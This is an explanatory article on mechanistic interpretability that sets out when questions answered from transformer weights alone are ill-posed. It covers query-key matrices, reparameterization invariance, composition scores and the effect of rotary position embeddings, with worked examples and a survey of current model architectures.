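# When architecture choices make weight-based interpretability questions ill-posed

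## What is a weight-based question, and when is it ill-posed?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Designers choose a network's architecture, and training determines its weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of numbers.

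Researchers answer a behavioral question about such a network by running it on chosen inputs, with or without measuring and changing what happens inside. A weight-based question is one they hope to answer from the parameters alone, by multiplying matrices together and interpreting the result, without running the network. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that findings from particular input sentences depend on those sentences, while an analysis of the weights can reveal global properties of the model. Such an analysis would appeal to an auditor who worries about an input that nobody thought to try.

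A weight-based question is ill-posed when no single object computed from the weights answers it, when equivalent weights give different answers, or when the answer does not constrain the model's behavior.

Researchers developed the standard weight-based questions on small, simple models. Many newer models rotate parts of their internal vectors by an angle that depends on position (rotary position embeddings), use neurons that multiply two values computed from their input (gated MLPs), send each token through only a few of many sub-networks (expert routing), or keep a running memory instead of a record of every past token (recurrent and linear-attention layers). We need to understand the simple case before we can judge how each change affects these questions.

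### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in the way that most circuit analysis still uses.

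An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The stream does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through linear maps and writes to it by addition, and this linearity makes much of the later algebra possible. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the stream to logits.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key is an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. The head uses these proportions to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by its output weights, and adds it to the residual stream.

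MLP layers work on each position separately. In the older design, a neuron takes one weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds the product back to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made little progress in understanding them.

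Networks seem to represent more features (properties of the text, such as its language or its tense) than they have dimensions, so features have to share directions. This is called superposition. Neurons have to share the residual stream's dimensions too, because a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it. Individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, which is why Sharkey and colleagues hold that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. This problem predates rotary embeddings and expert routing and would remain without them.

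### Fixed objects in an attention-only model

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. Their models add a position vector to the stream's vector just before the query and key weights act on it. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ and $p_i$ the vector for that position. Leaving aside normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer, and a constant divisor, the attention score between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ is

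$$s_{ij} = \big(W_Q(x_i+p_i)\big)^\top \big(W_K(x_j+p_j)\big) = (x_i+p_i)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, (x_j+p_j).$$

The query weights and key weights enter only through their product. That product is the query-key matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which scores how strongly one position attends to another. Expanding the brackets gives four terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}x_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}p_j.$$

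They cover content matched with content, the two mixed cases, and position matched with position. All four go through the same matrix. Position changes the vectors that enter $W_{QK}$ and leaves $W_{QK}$ itself alone, so it is a fixed object: the same for every input and every position. (Rotary embeddings put the position between the two factors, and the single matrix becomes a family of them.)

The value side is simpler. If $A_{ij}$ is the proportion of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds

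$$W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad W_{OV}=W_O W_V.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the output-value matrix, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. Where a head takes information from and what it takes are therefore separate parts of the algebra. If an experimenter records the attention patterns on one run and freezes them on the next, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens.

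Neither matrix means much to a human reader yet, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no labels. Tokens do have labels, so the next step is to multiply out to the tokens at each end. For a one-layer model with token vectors $t_i$ (a one in the place of the token, zeros elsewhere), the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

The term $W_UW_E$ is the direct path from a token to the prediction of the next token, and it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which. Each head adds a vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, whose entries give the effect of an attended token on each possible next token. The part of the attention score that depends only on the tokens comes from $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$, which has an entry for every pair of attending and attended tokens. These matrices and the position terms make up the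 whole model, but they are still a lot to read, since each expanded matrix has 2.5 billion entries with a vocabulary of 50,000.

The same multiplication works between any two components. If an earlier component writes through $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads through $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ is a virtual weight. It describes the direct linear effect of the earlier component on the later one, however many layers lie between them. It leaves out indirect effects that pass through the computations of intermediate layers.

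### Attention, copying and composition

In the one-layer case, large entries in the two expanded matrices correspond to patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the pair makes more likely. One head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But the head stores these patterns in factored form, with the query-key matrix relating "keep" to "in" and "at", and the output-value matrix relating "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither matrix pairs "in" with "mind" or "at" with "bay", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their expanded matrices. This is about as good as a weight-based answer gets, because it predicts specific mistakes and explains why the model makes them.

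Copying is the easiest behavior to detect across many heads at once. A head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues summarized this with the eigenvalues of $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, where a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens increases its own logits. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In their one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads were significantly copying by this measure, and inspecting the matrix entries supported this.

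The statistic is good evidence without being proof. Take a two-token vocabulary and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

where each column holds the effects of attending to one token. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases and claim only that positive eigenvalues mean copying on average.

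With two layers, heads can build on one another. A later head may use an earlier head's output in forming its queries, its keys or its values, and Elhage and colleagues speak of Q-, K- and V-composition accordingly. They measure K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ by

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

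where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Putting the transpose of $W^{h_2}_{QK}$ in its place gives the score for Q-composition, and putting $W^{h_2}_{OV}$ there gives V-composition. Later authors call all three composition scores. They need a baseline, because random matrices also overlap somewhat, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

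Elhage and colleagues used the scores to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text contains A B and later A again. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, so at B's position it writes the information that A came before. A second-layer head builds its keys from that information and its query from the current token, A. The two match, so the head attends to B, and its output-value matrix raises the logit of B. The weights supported each step of this account. The induction heads had strong K-composition with the previous-token head, and the eigenvalues were strongly positive for both matching and copying. When the researchers ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, the heads attended where the account predicted.

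The paper's original composition diagram was wrong because, to save time, the software had moved a factor from one end of the four-matrix product inside the norm to the other. This reordering is valid when computing eigenvalues or the trace, but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram still showed the previous-token link, but it also showed that two of the induction heads draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

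### Equivalent weights

A reparameterization changes a model's weights without changing the function the model computes. Transformers allow many reparameterizations. The simplest multiplies one attention head's query weights by any invertible matrix $S$ and its key weights by the inverse of the transpose of $S$. The two changes cancel in the query-key product.

A head with two dimensions shows what this does. Let the stream also have two dimensions, let "cat" have the vector $(1,0)$ and "dog" the vector $(0,1)$, and ignore position. Take

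$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each token attends to its own kind, "cat" with a score of 3 and "dog" with a score of 2. Now insert $S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$:

$$W_Q'=SW_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K'=(S^\top)^{-1}W_K=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\-3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

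$$W_Q'^\top W_K'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two heads behave identically on every possible input, but the first query dimension responds to "dog" only in the new weights. The query for "dog" is $(0,2)$ in the original weights and $(2,2)$ in the new ones. Whether the model gives "cat" and "dog" unrelated queries also depends on the set of weights, since the two queries are at right angles in the original and at 45 degrees in the new one. Questions about one factor are ill-posed here because their answers can differ between heads that behave identically. How strongly "dog" attends to "dog" depends only on the product, and is 2 in both cases.

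Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, prove in general that each head admits its own invertible matrix, which cancels in the product of the query and key weights. A layer with $h$ heads of dimension $d_k$ therefore has $h\,d_k^2$ free dimensions in those weights, or 49,152 for 12 heads of 64 dimensions. The same cancellation works between value and output weights. They also trained small GPT-style models with the query weights fixed to the identity matrix throughout. With the learning rate and attention scaling adjusted, the reduced model matched the full model's validation loss (2.944 for both) with 8% fewer parameters outside the embeddings. The separate query matrix was dispensable in these models, which had 117 to 124 million parameters, but the experiment does not settle what happens at larger scale.

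Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Karbevski and Mijoski acknowledge biases the optimizer toward a particular representative of the equivalence class. But a rotation $S$ leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the penalty does not distinguish between rotated versions, and individual query dimensions stay arbitrary. Any property the penalty does fix also reflects how the model was trained, and anyone who releases a model could refactor its heads beforehand without changing its outputs.

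The choice of coordinates for the residual stream is a broader freedom. If we rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model computes the same function. Without normalization, any invertible change of coordinates works. Even the query-key matrix then has different entries, though it gives each pair of tokens the same score because the embeddings have changed too. So asking "is the entry in row 5, column 17 of $W_{QK}$ large?" is as ill-posed as the question about query dimensions. The expanded matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$ avoids this problem because its rows and columns correspond to tokens.

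Composition scores fall in between. They use only products of weight matrices, so refactoring a head doesn't change them. Rotating the stream doesn't change them either, but Yamagiwa and colleagues note that a general change of coordinates does. They find that the scores can shift markedly after routine preprocessing meant to simplify the weights. Their alternative, the projection kernel, discards magnitudes and measures only how much the subspaces that two heads read and write overlap. How well either score identifies working circuits has to be tested by experiment. The quantity behind the faulty 2021 diagram does worse than both because it changes when a single head is refactored, so two copies of the same model could have produced different diagrams.

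The last freedom comes from softmax, whose output does not change when the same amount is added to every input. For a given attending token, only differences between attention scores matter, and Elhage and colleagues observe that scores for different queries are not comparable. Likewise, adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts all logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the expanded output-value matrix and can change its eigenvalues. The question "Does attending to this token raise its own logit?" therefore needs the qualifier "relative to other tokens", and an analyst should subtract the average unembedding row over the vocabulary from each row before computing anything.

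### A test in three parts

These examples suggest that a weight-based question is well-posed if it meets three requirements. One fixed object must answer it, the answer must be the same under every reparameterization, and the answer must constrain behavior, meaning that knowing it rules out outputs the model might otherwise have given. This test is specific to this reference and adapts Jacques Hadamard's definition of a well-posed mathematical problem, in which a solution exists, is unique, and varies continuously with the data. Existence and uniqueness carry over with little change, but continuity has no close counterpart here, so the requirement about behavior replaces it.

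A question that fails because it has no fixed object can often be repaired by specifying which object it refers to. Suppose a design replaces one matrix with an indexed family, such as one matrix for each distance between two tokens. Then "how strongly does this head match 'cat' with 'dog'?" has no answer, but the same question at a distance of three tokens may have one. Whether this repair works depends on the size of the family and whether the index can be known without running the model. Distances can be listed in advance, but in practice memory states that depend on the whole preceding text cannot.

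Failing on reparameterization usually means that the question was about bookkeeping, and the remedy is to ask about the product.

People overlook the requirement about behavior, which can be met to different degrees. In a one-layer attention-only model, the expanded matrices describe nearly the whole model, so their entries tightly constrain its behavior. In the twentieth layer of a large model, the query-key matrix is just as fixed, but it acts on vectors produced by nineteen earlier layers, and the token-to-token reading describes only one of very many paths. A head that has nothing to match may also attend heavily to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the attention has almost no effect. Some virtual weights exist only because features share dimensions, and these interference weights can look just like useful ones.

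It is also unclear whether a single head is the right thing to ask about. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each learned feature could draw on a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found signs that where a head attends and what it moves are coupled in practice, though the algebra separates them. They regard why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem. Even without a change of architecture, a query-key matrix can be fixed and unchanged by every reparameterization, yet give only a small part of the answer.

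### Which current models have these features

The simple case is now rare among leading models. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba, compared eleven high-performing open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. Ten of the eleven activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which indicates expert routing. Five contain recurrent or linear-attention layers. The comparison covers attention structure and size but not position encoding or MLP type. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* reports that, in general, rotary embeddings have replaced absolute ones, and SwiGLU, a gated MLP, has replaced older designs. One exception is the Korean model described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which has 250 billion parameters and no position embeddings.

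| Feature | Open-weight models with it | Open-weight models without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | The usual choice | Solar Open 2 | Raschka; *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
| Gated MLPs | The usual choice, as SwiGLU | No exception named | Raschka |
| Expert routing | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3, K2-Horizon, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Qwen3.8-27B | Tan and colleagues |
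| Recurrent or linear-attention layers | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3, K2-Horizon, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Tan and colleagues |

Developers' own documents agree with the survey where they overlap. DeepSeek's V4 model card (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with two kinds of compressed attention. Later releases continue the pattern. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* lists Meta's Muse Spark Open, added in October, as an expert-routing model with 816 billion parameters. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reports that the model, released in December, has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active.

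The recurrent row needs careful reading because a model can have an architectural feature in only some of its layers. Kimi K3 and the three Qwen3.8 models in the table use three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Tan and colleagues found that all eleven models keep some path by which a query can retrieve individual earlier tokens. All eleven therefore still have query-key matrices, and a question that is ill-posed in one layer may be well-posed in another.

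Closed developers disclose much less. In the newsletter analysis *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*, boringbot observes that neither Anthropic's materials on Claude Opus nor OpenAI's published documentation describes components in comparable detail. An outside auditor cannot fill in the table's row for such a model, so cannot tell which weight-based questions would be ill-posed even if the developer offered to answer them.

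## What do rotary position embeddings do to the query-key matrix?

In the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, position changes the vectors that enter the query-key matrix but not the matrix itself. With rotary position embeddings (RoPE), the head computes its query and key from the residual stream without any position vector, then rotates both by angles that depend on their tokens' positions. The rotation therefore comes between the query and key weight matrices, whose product is the query-key matrix.

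Rotary position embeddings group a head's $d$ query and key dimensions into $d/2$ pairs. Each pair spans a plane, and in plane $k$ the vector turns by $\theta_k$ radians per token position. The standard speeds are $\theta_k=b^{-2(k-1)/d}$, with $b=10{,}000$. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) note in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token (about 57 degrees) and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. Designers choose the speeds before training. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which slows the slowest planes further.

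Write $R$ for the matrix that turns every plane by one token's worth, so that $R^i$ is the rotation at position $i$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the score between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=(R^iW_Qx_i)^\top(R^jW_Kx_j)=x_i^\top W_Q^\top R^{\,j-i}\,W_Kx_j .$$

The absolute positions have dropped out and only their difference remains. With the offset $\delta=i-j$, the single query-key matrix becomes

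$$W_{QK}(\delta)=W_Q^\top R^{-\delta}\,W_K ,$$

which is an indexed family with one member for each offset. A model that reads 128,000 tokens has 128,000 members per head.

Unlike the older design, rotary attention has no separate position terms in its score, so the one term that matches content also carries all the positional information (O'Desky, 2026, *On attention heads and bilinear forms*).

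*RoVE* (2026) points out that rotary embeddings add no position information to the values, so the question "what does this head copy?" still refers to one fixed output-value matrix. *RoVE* also proposes rotating the values, and a model built that way would have a family of output-value matrices as well as query-key matrices.

### Two fixed matrices for each plane

The members of the family are closely related. Let $P_k$ be the matrix that keeps plane $k$ and deletes every other dimension, and let $J_k$ do the same while also giving the plane a quarter turn. Any rotation of a plane is a cosine times the first plus a sine times the second, so

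$$W_{QK}(\delta)=\sum_{k}\Big[\cos(\delta\theta_k)\,C_k-\sin(\delta\theta_k)\,S_k\Big],\qquad C_k=W_Q^\top P_kW_K,\quad S_k=W_Q^\top J_kW_K .$$

The matrices $C_k$ and $S_k$ do not depend on position or input. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 planes, so it has 128 fixed matrices, each of rank at most two, in place of a single query-key matrix. Together they reproduce every matrix in the family exactly. Roughly, $C_k$ measures how well queries and keys line up in plane $k$, and $S_k$ measures how far one is turned relative to the other, which determines the offset at which they line up best.

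If a head has one plane that turns 1 radian per token, and a token X has the same unit vector as its query and key, then the score is $\cos\delta$. This is because the dot product of a vector with a rotated copy of itself has no sine part, a fact that *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) uses in its proofs. The table gives this case and three variations.

| Head | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
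|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plane, 1 radian per token | 1 | 0.54 | -0.42 | -0.99 |
| One plane, 0.001 radian per token | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both planes, half the squared length in each | 1 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Fast plane, query turned back by one token | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | -0.42 |

In the first row, the answer to "Does this head match X to X?" depends on the offset. The head strongly favors X at offset 0 and strongly disfavors it at offset 3, and the score climbs back to 0.96 at offset 6. In the second row, the question is nearly as well-posed as it was without rotation. The score is still 0.995 after 100 tokens and falls to 0.54 after 1,000.

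In real heads, different planes rotate at different speeds. With 64 planes and a base of 10,000, 16 planes turn by at most 0.1 radian over 100 tokens, but all 64 turn by more than that over 1,000. Treating the query-key matrix as fixed is therefore an approximation, and its error depends on which planes the head uses and how far apart the query and key tokens are.

The last row of the table shows a head that prefers the previous token. Wendler (2025) built such a head by hand in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*. Wendler assumed that one component of the residual stream is constant, made every key from that component alone, and made every query the same vector rotated back by one position. Once the scores were scaled up, the head attended almost entirely to the previous token, whatever the tokens were. In the older design, an analyst could look for this behavior in the position-to-position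 term. In this hand-built head, it comes from a constant vector passing through the same matrices that match content, so an analyst has to know that the residual stream contains that constant.

Weight-only studies often examine the query-key matrix at only one offset. O'Desky surveyed 9,512 heads in fourteen models and, for the two that use rotary embeddings, reported the matrix at offset 0, which describes how a token attends to itself. One of the survey's results holds at all offsets. The average of a query-key matrix and its transpose has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. But O'Desky proves that almost any choice of query and key weights has this property, so we can't learn anything about a particular head from it.

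The survey also found that trained matrices tend toward symmetry, meaning that token A tends to attend to token B about as strongly as B attends to A. In each model, between 76% and 99% of heads were more symmetric than random ones. This measure can change with the offset. If the one-plane head above has identical query and key weights, its matrix is fully symmetric at offset 0, but at offset 2 the symmetric part makes up only 17% of the matrix's squared size.

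Composition scores contain the query-key matrix, so they also need an offset. Learned components of the query and key weights also interact differently at each offset. But the subspace that a head's queries or keys can read from is the same at every offset, because a rotation inside the head cannot add or remove directions in the residual stream. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues compares only subspaces, so it still gives a single number.

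### Fewer equivalent weights

Rotation makes the first requirement for a well-posed question harder to meet and the second easier. Suppose we add a rotation of 1 radian per token to the two-dimensional "cat" and "dog" head, whose original and refactored weights behaved identically without it. At offset 0, both versions still score "cat" with "cat" at 3. At offset 1, the original scores the same pair at 1.62 and the refactored version scores it at -0.90, so the two versions are now different models.

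Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which changes to the query and key weights preserve every score. The two changes must cancel even with the rotation for any offset applied between them. At offset 0, one change must undo the other, as it must without rotary embeddings. The other offsets also require the change to commute with every rotation, meaning that the order in which they are applied doesn't matter. When all planes turn at different speeds, the only matrices that commute with every rotation are those that rotate and rescale each plane separately.

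Each plane therefore has one free angle and one free scale. This gives a 64-dimensional head 64 free dimensions in its query and key weights, compared with 4,096 without rotary embeddings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) proves that, except for a negligible set of unusual weights, these changes of angle and scale and reordering the heads are the only ways to reparameterize an attention layer's query and key weights. Value and output weights keep their full freedom because no rotation separates them.

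This adds structure to the weights by making individual planes meaningful. A change that rotates and rescales each plane separately cancels inside every $C_k$ and $S_k$, so each of these matrices is the same in all equivalent versions of the head. The question of what a plane contributes to the match therefore has a definite answer. The same question about dimensions 13 and 14 of an unrotated head does not, because a refactoring can spread their contribution over all the other dimensions.

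The free scales can still mislead an analysis of the keys or queries alone. Doubling the keys in one plane and halving the queries in the same plane doesn't affect what the model does, but it changes the lengths of the keys and the angles between them. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that point in similar directions. KeyDiff could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Their replacement for KeyDiff's similarity measure is how much swapping one key for another would change the attention scores, averaged over the queries that occur. It gives the same result for equivalent weights, but it requires running the model to collect the queries.

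### A measure of positional capacity from weights alone

If the family is computable, an analyst can ask how much it varies. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, defines a number $\rho$ for each head:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\delta\in\mathcal D}\frac{\lVert W_{QK}(\delta)-W_{QK}(0)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}(0)\rVert_F^2},\qquad \mathcal D=\{1,2,4,8,\dots\}.$$

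The offsets run up to the context length, the longest text the model handles. Each offset is double the previous one because the rotation speeds of the planes are also spaced by a constant factor. A head with $\rho=0$ gives a pair of vectors the same score at every sampled offset. For a one-plane head with identical query and key weights, averaging over offsets 1, 2 and 4 gives $\rho=2.35$ if the plane rotates 1 radian per token and $\rho=0.000007$ if it rotates 0.001 radian per token.

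Bento compared $\rho$ with an induction score, which measures how strongly a head behaves like an induction head when the model reads repeated random sequences. An induction head has to find an earlier match wherever it occurs, so it should depend little on the offset. The correlation was negative in all four models, which range from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Rank correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | The ten strongest induction heads all lie in |
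|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | -0.74 | the lowest 14% by $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | -0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | -0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | -0.59 | the lowest 30% |

This weight-based result on rotary models uses the whole family of query-key matrices, whereas O'Desky's survey used only one member. It is better at narrowing a search than at identifying particular heads. The lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is about 300 heads, and someone looking for the ten strongest induction heads would still have to run the model to test them.

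Bento states that $\rho$ measures how much a head can use position, not how much it does. A head with a high $\rho$ may ignore position on a given input, because the vectors that reach it may have little or no component in the planes that rotate quickly. If $\rho=0$, the scores do not depend on the sampled offsets, but the converse is not guaranteed. $\rho$ also changes when all of a query's scores shift by the same amount, even though such a shift does not affect the softmax output. Bento expects weight decay to keep such shifts small but does not measure them.

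A second experiment, with YaRN, is harder to interpret. YaRN alters the rotation speeds so that a model can read longer texts. Applying it to every head of Mistral-7B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37 on short texts. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ raised perplexity to 12.92. Bento reports no comparison with a random half, so the smaller increase may come from altering fewer heads.

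### How trained heads use fast and slow planes

We can learn part of how a head uses its planes only by running the model. Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 planes each, on ten Shakespeare quotations and measured the average length of the queries and keys in every plane. Both were much longer in the slow planes. Either length alone means little because it depends on the plane's free scale. Their product doesn't depend on that scale, and it limits how much the plane can add to the score.

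The exceptions were mostly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the fastest planes. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, both regardless of content. Fast planes suit this because they fall out of alignment after a single step, so they can pick out one offset sharply. Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can concentrate its attention on the current or previous token as sharply as desired, and that a head without any position encoding cannot. Their counterexample for the second claim uses repeated tokens, which such a head cannot distinguish.

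Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow planes carry meaning, because distance matters least there. One head in Gemma 7B appears to use both meaning and position. It attends to the token just before if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The slow planes are not perfectly stable, because even at 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a plane makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens. For the one-plane case, Barbero and colleagues prove that no head can stay focused on a target token in arbitrarily long texts.

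Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, gives some large slow planes a different job. A rotary offset feature is a plane in which the dot product of the average query and the average key is lower at every later offset, up to the context length $L$, than it is at offset 0. Let $\phi$ be the angle from the average query to the average key at offset 0, measured in the direction of rotation, and let the plane turn by $\theta$ per token. Each extra token of distance turns the query by $\theta$ toward the key, so the dot product is proportional to $\cos(\phi-\theta\delta)$. It can stay below its starting value only if

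$$\theta<\frac{2\pi}{L}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi>\pi+\frac{L\theta}{2}.$$

The first condition means that the plane never completes a full turn. An analyst can check this condition from the model's configuration, without looking at the weights.

Jonasson tested both conditions on Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Only 28% to 31% of the planes were slow enough, but they included at least 92% of the outliers, the planes with unusually long average keys. Any tendency for outliers to occur in slow planes would produce much of that result. The condition on the angle is a more informative test, and it captured between 66% and 100% of the outliers, depending on the model and the threshold for counting a plane as an outlier.

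In one Phi-1 head, a slow plane contributes about -35 to the score at offset 0, by far the most in magnitude of any plane in the head. This barely changes for offsets up to about 50 tokens, so it lowers those scores almost equally and softmax cancels it. At larger offsets, the faster planes come back into alignment and would raise the scores of distant tokens, but the slow plane keeps the total down. Of more than 800 keys, only those of the end-of-text marker and the first line break pointed the same way as the average query in the slow plane, and these two tokens received much of the head's attention.

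The strong mismatch between typical queries and keys in $W_{QK}(0)$ has almost no effect on this head's attention among nearby tokens, so someone reading only that matrix could wrongly conclude that the head avoids those keys. The plane rotates slowly, yet much of its effect is positional, so we cannot tell from speed alone whether a plane matches content.

### Can we move the rotation somewhere else?

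Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep a single query-key matrix for every rotary head. They do it by rotating the token vectors before the matrix acts on them. In the notation used here,

$$s_{ij}=\big(M^Q_i x_i\big)^\top W_{QK}\,\big(M^K_j x_j\big),\qquad M^Q_i=W_Q^{+}R^iW_Q,\quad M^K_j=W_K^{+}R^jW_K ,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. To see that this works, multiply $M^Q_i$ by $W_Q$. The product $W_QW_Q^{+}$ is the identity, which leaves $R^iW_Q$, the ordinary rotated query weights. The keys work the same way.

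The identity $W_QW_Q^{+}=I$ holds only if the query weights have full rank, so that no dimension of the head is a combination of the others. Numerical accuracy also requires the weights to be well conditioned, meaning that the ratio of their largest to smallest singular value is not enormous. A head with one dimension shrunk nearly to zero would fail this condition. Franco and colleagues found ratios below 1,000, and usually far lower, in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

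The rewriting is exact, but it moves the dependence on position into the token vectors. In the one-plane example with identity weights, $W_{QK}$ is the identity matrix, and the scores of 1, 0.54, -0.42 and -0.99 come entirely from $M^Q_i$ and $M^K_j$, which differ at every position. X is therefore a different vector at each position, and "Does this head match X to X?" has as many answers as before, even though an identity matrix seems to match every vector with itself. The companion note *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes the aim as absorbing the effects of position into transformed token vectors.

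This is a good trade-off for Franco and colleagues, who trace which earlier components caused a head to attend to a token in a particular prompt and so already know every position. Their earlier method needed a separate matrix for each position, while the new one needs a single matrix decomposition per head. The new method is also more convenient for an auditor who wants a statement about all prompts, but it gives no new answer, because the fixed matrix is the same as the offset-0 matrix in the family.

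### Keys with an unrotated part

Many designers rotate only some of a head's dimensions. The score then has two parts,

$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top W_{\text{fixed}}\,x_j+x_i^\top W_{\text{rot}}(\delta)\,x_j ,$$

and the first is an ordinary query-key matrix that is the same at every offset. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, list how widely the share varies. Pythia and Qwen3-Next rotate 25% of the dimensions, Phi-2 rotates 40%, Nemotron-4-340B rotates 50%, and the Llama models and most of the Qwen series rotate all of them.

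To find ways to save memory, Khan and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, rotating different shares of each head's query-key dimensions. Rotating about 10% of the dimensions gave nearly the same final training loss as rotating all of them, while rotating 4% or none gave a higher loss. The result also bears on the readability of the weights, because it suggests that a developer could leave about 90% of these dimensions unrotated with little increase in training loss.

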